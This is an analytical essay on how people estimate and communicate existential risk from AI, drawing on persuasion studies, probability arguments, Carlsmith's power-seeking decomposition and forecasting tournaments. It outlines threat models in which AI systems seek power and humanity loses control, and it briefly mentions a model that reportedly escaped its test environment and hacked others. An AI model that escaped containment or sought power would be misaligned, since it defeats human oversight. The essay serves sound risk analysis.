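In their experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, Hoes and Gilardi also measured how much alarming headlines change beliefs about catastrophe. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*. Those who saw headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 points higher in another. These shifts are small. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this wording might mix up likelihood with severity.

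They also found one hint that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In their second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance once they corrected for the number of tests. It did not reappear in a larger experiment three weeks later.

Longer texts may have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read a packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less faith in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI. The questions about safety testing and control were worded differently before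 and after the reading, which may account for some of those results, but the question about society was the same both times.

The main experiment tested the effect of style. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, some of which described the systems in human terms. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Readers' opinions changed about as much either way. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its language. But their frightening packet was alarming in both substance and tone, so we can't tell from it which changed people's minds.

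Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to comparing fear with argument. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, setting out the case for worrying about alignment
- an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
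- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction

Readers liked Russell's excerpt best, but Field found no significant difference in how the four texts changed people's beliefs. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that a frightening story easily persuades experts.

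Newcomers' estimates seem easier to change. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, and then Kestin, a physicist, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. The 89 people who answered both surveys raised their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from 50.5% to 56.9%, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

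That average includes people who responded very differently. Of the 15 newcomers, who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers also became more confident, perhaps because they were learning arguments the experts already knew, or because they hadn't yet heard the best replies. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the person trying to persuade them was also one of the researchers.

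A short explanation can have a similar effect. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson reports a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Some may have said this because they felt they ought to after reading a warning, and without a control group we can't tell how many.

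Getting people to act is a separate problem, and warning them of extinction appears to be a poor way to do it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which would most and least motivate them to take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation, so they had good reason to look for messages that work. Their result counts against the view that talk of extinction is an easy and effective way to stir up a crowd.

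Their explanation is less well supported than their result. They appeal to terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing views. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a classic experiment behind that theory in 21 laboratories and did not find the effect. A simpler explanation is that people can picture losing a job and know whom to complain to about it.

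Campaigners seem to be drawing the same lesson. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then discussing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and raising future catastrophes last. The advice comes from a consultancy's focus groups, which are weak evidence.

Stronger feelings don't guarantee action either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on climate change in which American parents read AI-written messages presented as letters from the future. The letters strengthened the parents' emotions but did not make them more willing to act.

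Feeling may also make bad reasoning harder to notice. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), researchers took fallacious arguments, such as the claim that flu vaccines are useless because they sometimes don't work, and had AI add a sentence of storytelling or swap in loaded words. People became worse at spotting the fallacies. So readers who find a warning about AI gripping, or a dismissal of one satisfying, have some reason to write out the argument's premises in plain words before deciding whether to believe it.

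### People who have thought about it for years

Nearly all these participants were students, paid online volunteers or members of an audience, and they answered within minutes or hours. Hubinger and Pinker have been thinking about AI for years, so an experiment on how a stranger reacts to five headlines can't show what produced either man's view. The little evidence about people who know the subject comes from Field's survey and the ten self-described experts at Harvard. It suggests that a single message hardly changes their views, but it doesn't show how they formed them.

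Schubert and colleagues questioned 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who read the standard story and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86%) thought extinction was uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public. This suggests that such people differ from the public in how much they value humanity's future, whatever they think of the odds. They might have taken up the cause because they already had those values, or acquired the values from colleagues, and a single survey can't show which.

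There is even less evidence about anxiety. According to PsyPost, Americans who were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact. That fits the critics' suspicion, but an unfavourable view of AI's impact is not an estimate of extinction risk, and the correlation doesn't show which came first. The respondents were also members of the general public, not specialists. To find out whether anxious temperaments explain specialists' alarm, researchers would have to measure students' anxiety before they heard the risk argument, then see whether the anxious ones were more likely to accept it after studying the same material.

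## Whether an event without precedent can be given a probability

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agrees with the second remark and asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Hinton's remarks are consistent, because someone can think 10% is within reason and also think that no known method gives grounds for preferring it to 3% or 30%. Critics conclude that such numbers have no place in politics. Defenders reply that people who refuse to give a number still have to decide what to do about AI, and that their decisions make sense only if the risk falls within some range.

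### Three ways to justify an estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is sound. Inductive estimates come from counting past cases, deductive ones from a theory of how something works, and subjective ones from the forecaster's own judgement.

Induction works well for car insurance. An insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers. These drivers form the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. The insurer has to decide whether to group drivers by city, age or type of car, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on the possibility in 2015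 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

People have proposed reference classes for extinction by AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

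The choice of reference class can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a woman compares AI to a thousand earlier inventions, none of which killed everyone. A rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second, which gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. A list of ten thousand inventions would give about 0.01%, so even this figure depends on how finely she divides the history of technology. Her brother compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species and decides that one such arrival in five wiped out a weaker rival, so his estimate is 20%. Counting more cases won't settle their disagreement, because it is about what AI resembles.

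Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with Sherlock Holmes, who says he has exactly a two-in-three chance of catching a suspect. Holmes can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel in one of six busts of Napoleon. Real forecasters rarely have a theory this complete, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among existential risks, a large asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should happen. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide.

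Without the physics, extending a trend is much less reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths followed a clear mathematical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of about three in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern held over a thousandfold range of deaths, and the calculation extends it ten-million-fold further. If the trend line curves down very slightly, the true chance could be a thousand times lower. Even with asteroids, as titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect one.

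There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Pinker made the same complaint two years later, calling them "moods with decimal points", the phrase Robbins quotes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining that basis. A good record on other questions doesn't help much, since we wouldn't believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year, even if they had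 called every recent election correctly.

One survey gives the charge some support. As titotal reports, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. If respondents had held settled views of the odds, the way the question was asked would not have changed the median so much.

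But "feelings" seems the wrong word for what more practised forecasters do. Participants in the Institute's 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. That is speculation, and possibly bad speculation, but other people can say what is wrong with it, which they couldn't do with a feeling.

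### Who has to be convinced

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on extinction forecasts, but they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They largely agree with Alexander's defence of the practice, are fine with extinction forecasting as academic work, and think it may help companies and other private decision makers.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason as well as a statistical one. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government has to justify a restriction to the people it burdens, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because others can decline the bet. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a rule against releasing AI models openly. A company that had built its business on open models could fairly ask why it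 should make that sacrifice, and a survey of experts' hunches would be a poor justification.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) worries that when Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment at Anthropic, says 10%, most people assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This is an equally good reason to be careful with Hubinger's figure and with a computer scientist's claim that the risk is practically zero.

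Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Price puts it on those who oppose them, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas. Douglas observes that courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, while emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients to avoid missing a real case. Price reasons that AI policy should work like the emergency room and accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real catastrophe.

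The comparison with courts has some force too, since restrictions would fall on people who have done nothing wrong. But it is hard to apply Narayanan and Kapoor's principle only to restrictions. A government that lets a company build superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever danger there is because it believes that danger is acceptable, and reasonable people reject that belief as well. One reader of their essay asked how they could call forecasts so unreliable and still claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. They had promised to argue for this claim in a later essay, but it is a judgement of probability like the ones they criticise.

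### What a number adds to "unlikely"

Alexander thinks people can use subjective, or non-frequentist, probabilities for things that will happen once or never. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept his defence of this view, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

Alexander first considers language, and thinks percentages express degrees of unlikelihood more clearly than phrases do, even if we keep inventing new ones. Experts might conclude that people are very unlikely to land on Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy is close to impossible. A space agency might plan quite differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% one.

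People can misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this story to show that a number means different things to different people, and say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. The story seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if Khan had said only that catastrophe was unlikely, nobody would have noticed how far her view was from theirs.

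Another common complaint is that people who give a percentage are claiming knowledge they don't have. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. He would give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and also on a coin he suspected was biased in an unknown direction. The two coins are equivalent for a single bet, but ten heads in a row would greatly raise his estimate for the suspect coin and barely change it for the fair one. Someone who gives a p(doom) should therefore say what would change it, and by how much.

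Alexander also says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. He adds that nobody is in that position, since everyone knows, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The 50% rule also fails when there are more than two possibilities. Someone who knew nothing about how humanity will end would have to give AI, a virus and a nuclear war a 50% chance each of ending it, and these add up to 150%.

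A milder form of this mistake is probably common. In titotal's example, a man named Ed estimates the chance of a giant eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed was right to be humble about his knowledge, but that is no reason to give a rare event a 5% chance. Some people who give AI a 5% chance of killing everyone may be reasoning as Ed did.

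Skilled forecasters provide the best evidence that numbers for one-off events can be useful. Alexander describes Samotsvety, a well-calibrated team, meaning that events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. If someone insists that 17% isn't *really* the probability of a president's impeachment, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability", so long as people use it in the same way. He gives 20% as his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100, so at least one of his figures has the date that Pinker finds missing. But Samotsvety's 17% is useful because of the team's record on similar questions, and nobody has a record on extinction. Alexander grants that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about Mars or impeachment.

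Numerical estimates also show how opinion is changing. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions that it wouldn't. Russia invaded on 24 February. Estimates of extinction could be useful in a similar way even if their absolute level is doubtful, though they might rise only because a frightening story had been in the news.

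### Doing nothing is a judgement too

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a precaution that would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and that it values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. By expected value, the precaution is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.02%, since half of 0.02% of $100 trillion is $10 billion. A minister can apply this test without a precise estimate, by judging only whether the risk is above or below 0.02%. One who turns the precaution down because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if it were below 0.02%. Perhaps the minister doubts that the precaution would work, or wants to use a rule that doesn't involve probabilities, but those positions need defending too.

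Price argues that people who manage risks have to use imprecise and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Before the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a large trial to draw on. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, so the engineers' rough figure was a much better basis for deciding whether to launch. But the engineers had test results and two dozen earlier flights, which is far more evidence than anyone has for superintelligence.

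Even a good estimate may not help much with a decision. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether people would want it in laptops and games consoles. A minister who learned that p(doom) was exactly 10% still wouldn't know which laws would lower it.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI risk also lacks a baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and a government can then ask how much a deflection programme would help. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, and people who state a p(doom) seldom say how much of that work they are assuming.

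### Multiplying the steps

Some defenders try to explain their figures by breaking the catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In outline, the six steps are that by 2070:

1. it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan and understand their own situation
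2. people have strong incentives to build and use them
3. it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that will but still look worth using
4. some of the systems in use do seek power in damaging ways
5. this grows until humanity has permanently lost control
6. that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Splitting up the claim makes it easier to see what evidence is relevant to it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for instance, matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and researchers can look for evidence of this.

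Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. His lowest and highest plausible figures for the steps gave results of about 1% and about 40%. The result of any long chain of steps depends heavily on the inputs. Six steps at 60% give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, while six at 90% give 53%. Someone who never claims more than 90% confidence in anything therefore can't get above 53% by this method, however good the evidence is.

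Critics object that splitting a claim into steps biases the answer downwards, and titotal gives an example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. He had probably not allowed for how strongly Trump's surviving the early stages would be evidence that he could survive the later ones.

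A made-up case shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers any one step on its own will correctly give it a 60% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. But the true chance of disaster is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.3⁶, which is about 27%. Once several steps have happened, AI is almost certainly hard to control, so the estimates for the remaining steps should be close to 90%.

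The bias can also make catastrophe seem more likely. A defender could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and give each a 60% chance. Survival would then get 4.7%, and catastrophe about 95%. Carlsmith tried to check for this kind of framing effect by reducing his six premises to three, and again got about 5%. He admits that the check isn't worth much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. His estimate also leaves out disasters that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things.

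### Averaging over rival views

The brother and sister who compared AI to different things might each concede that the other could be right. If they give equal weight to 0.1% and 20%, their combined estimate depends on how they average the two. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, roughly seven times the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 1.4%.

A decision should use the arithmetic mean of the possible probabilities rather than the geometric mean. If half of a hundred identical-looking dams have a 0.1% chance of failing this year and the other half have a 20% chance, we should expect 50 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.2 failures, or about ten. An engineer responsible for one of these dams who can't tell which kind it is should therefore plan for a 10% chance of failure. If she used the geometric mean, she would plan for between one and two failures in every hundred dams, which is far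 too few.

The geometric mean is better suited than the arithmetic mean to combining guesses at a fixed quantity when people tend to be wrong by large factors. If one person guesses that Tanzania has 7 million people and another guesses 700 million, the geometric mean is 70 million, which is about right, while the arithmetic mean is over 350 million.

This choice matters a great deal in the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* by Bates, whose background is in health economics. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate the probability of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The table gives their average answers. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened and that somebody has already built an AI with general abilities like a human's.

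| Step | All 42 | The 14 experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
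| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| The whole risk, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step is included because Bates counted only disasters caused by an out-of-control AI. In both groups, the product of the step probabilities is lower than the direct answer, which fits the complaint about splitting claims into steps. But the gap is small compared with the disagreements between people.

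Bates's headline figure is nevertheless 1.6%. The respondents' answers varied widely, and Bates treated that variation as uncertainty about each step, simulating many possible worlds by drawing a value for each step and multiplying the values. A single low value makes the whole product low, so most of the simulated worlds were fairly safe, and more than half had a risk below 3%. But if the draws are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the simulation's arithmetic mean has to stay close to 18.7%. The 1.6% figure is a geometric mean, which describes a typical world rather than the average loss across all of them.

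Bates's conclusion that people worried about AI have been systematically overestimating the risk doesn't follow for anyone deciding by expected loss. They should use the higher figure, for the same reason as the engineer. Bates's other conclusion is better. If most possible worlds are quite safe and a few are very dangerous, it is worth spending a good deal to find out which kind we live in. Bates adds that even 1.6% wouldn't be reassuring, and compares it to donating bone marrow to a stranger when the operation has a 1.6% chance of killing the donor.

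Critics can attack the arithmetic mean more effectively by disputing the weights. If the sister gives her brother's comparison a 10% chance of being right instead of 50%, her estimate falls from 10% to 2.1%. If she gives it a 1% chance, her estimate falls to 0.3%, but about two-thirds of that still comes from his 20%. To defend her figure, she therefore has to say how likely she thinks his comparison is to be right, and why.

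### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A critic may think that there is a good argument for a very low number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low number is hard to justify by any single argument. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

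P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

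One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish between errors in the theory, errors in the model built on it, and errors in calculation. People get even simple calculations wrong, including when lives depend on them. Hospitals, for example, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

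Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low. Sandberg later wrote in *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards* that an argument for zero risk establishes only about a 99% chance of zero risk.

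Suppose a critic has an argument that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. She is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be 1% if it weren't. Her estimate should be 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.1%, which is a thousand times the figure from her argument. The same correction lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who is 80% sure of an argument for 99%, and would otherwise say 10%, should come down to about 81%. Estimates in the middle usually move much less, so the correction matters more for people near certainty than for Hubinger.

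The possibility that an argument is wrong doesn't justify worrying about everything. If we found a mistake in an argument that aliens won't land next year, we would still have no reason to expect aliens, so P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument fails, would still be tiny. For AI, the main difficulty is estimating this term. The critic's 1% is her estimate of the risk if her best argument fails, so she can't derive it from that argument. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that forecasters can't use a model to estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, and conclude that anyone who takes this kind of error seriously will end up guessing. They are right, but a critic who is sure that the risk is negligible has to make the same guess, and her answer has to be very small.

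She can do better by finding more arguments, as long as they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The claims that AI can't plan, can't run a laboratory and can't deceive its makers are each a reason for calm, but they aren't independent if they all rest on what today's models fail to do, because one better model could refute all three.

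## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys have found

Researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists and superforecasters about AI catastrophe, because calculation can't settle the odds. The specialists know the technology. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and they know how to turn scattered evidence into a probability.

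### A tournament that changed few minds

The most thorough attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields including AI, nuclear war and climate change. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

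Forecasts about 2100 are hard to score because nobody will know for decades who was right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identified this slow feedback as a reason why ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly. To address the problem, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts.

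Suppose two panels separately estimate how many lives a lockdown would save, and each earns more the closer its estimate is to the other's. If neither panel knows anything special about the other, its best strategy is to work out the true answer and trust the other panel to do the same. The organisers can pay everyone immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring.

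They doubt that reciprocal scoring works as well for AI extinction. It assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to study. It also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say, but future participants can copy the XPT's medians now that they are public. Reciprocal scoring also discourages dissent, because someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects everyone else to say 1% gets a better score by answering 1%.

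These were the answers on extinction caused by AI by 2100. A quarter of each group answered at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter answered at or above the upper quartile.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts differed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. More than a quarter of the experts gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster. Critics and defenders who cite "the experts" are therefore choosing one part of a very wide range.

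Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that prior beliefs drove the forecasts, but the participants may instead have already known the main arguments, so that the discussion had little to add. Even so, someone who hears nothing new has some reason to revise their forecast on learning that equally careful people disagree, unless they have grounds for thinking those people are worse judges of the question.

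### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The XPT also asked about nearer events, partly to find out whether one side had better judgement. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with those outcomes. Four of the questions concerned AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

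| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

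Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent. But language models improving faster than expected would produce all four, so the real ratio is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65. This evidence also bears much more on premise one of the risk argument than on premise two.

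The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. In both climate technology and AI, the specialists expected faster change than the generalists did. Perhaps the AI experts understood their field better than the climate experts understood theirs, or perhaps specialists tend to expect fast change in whatever they study and the AI experts happened to be in a field where that was correct.

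Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. This undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts these extinction forecasts at all should prefer the superforecasters'. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen, which favors rules that never predict such events. A "no change" rule would have an excellent record until a catastrophe happened.

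The Institute then compared people's accuracy with their views on long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. So the XPT provides no evidence that worried people are poor forecasters or unusually good ones. With only 38 questions, though, the comparison could have missed a modest link in either direction.

### Why the two sides disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute next brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

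In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. A good crux had to have an answer by 2030. It also had to shift beliefs a lot on average, with each possible answer weighted by its likelihood, so a question failed if only an extremely unlikely answer would persuade anyone. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one of the twenty percentage points.

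The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when such harm might come, and how much time people would have to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from broader differences in worldview that weren't specific to AI. A sceptic who thinks societies usually change slowly and adapt will find a sudden catastrophe improbable, whether from AI or a virus.

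### What the panel thought in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys specialists, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Since the XPT, superforecasters have caught up with specialists in their expectations of AI progress. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 levels, twice as much as the specialists', and the two groups' forecasts became nearly identical.

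They had good reason to revise their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Specialists had also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

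The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median specialist's probability, under two scenarios, of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel considered the question between May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

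| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the median specialist on the panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger's figure for everyone dying within a decade is more than 10%, over twice as high for a much worse outcome. Hubinger may know things about unreleased models that the panel doesn't, but a newspaper reader shouldn't take that figure for the typical specialist's opinion.

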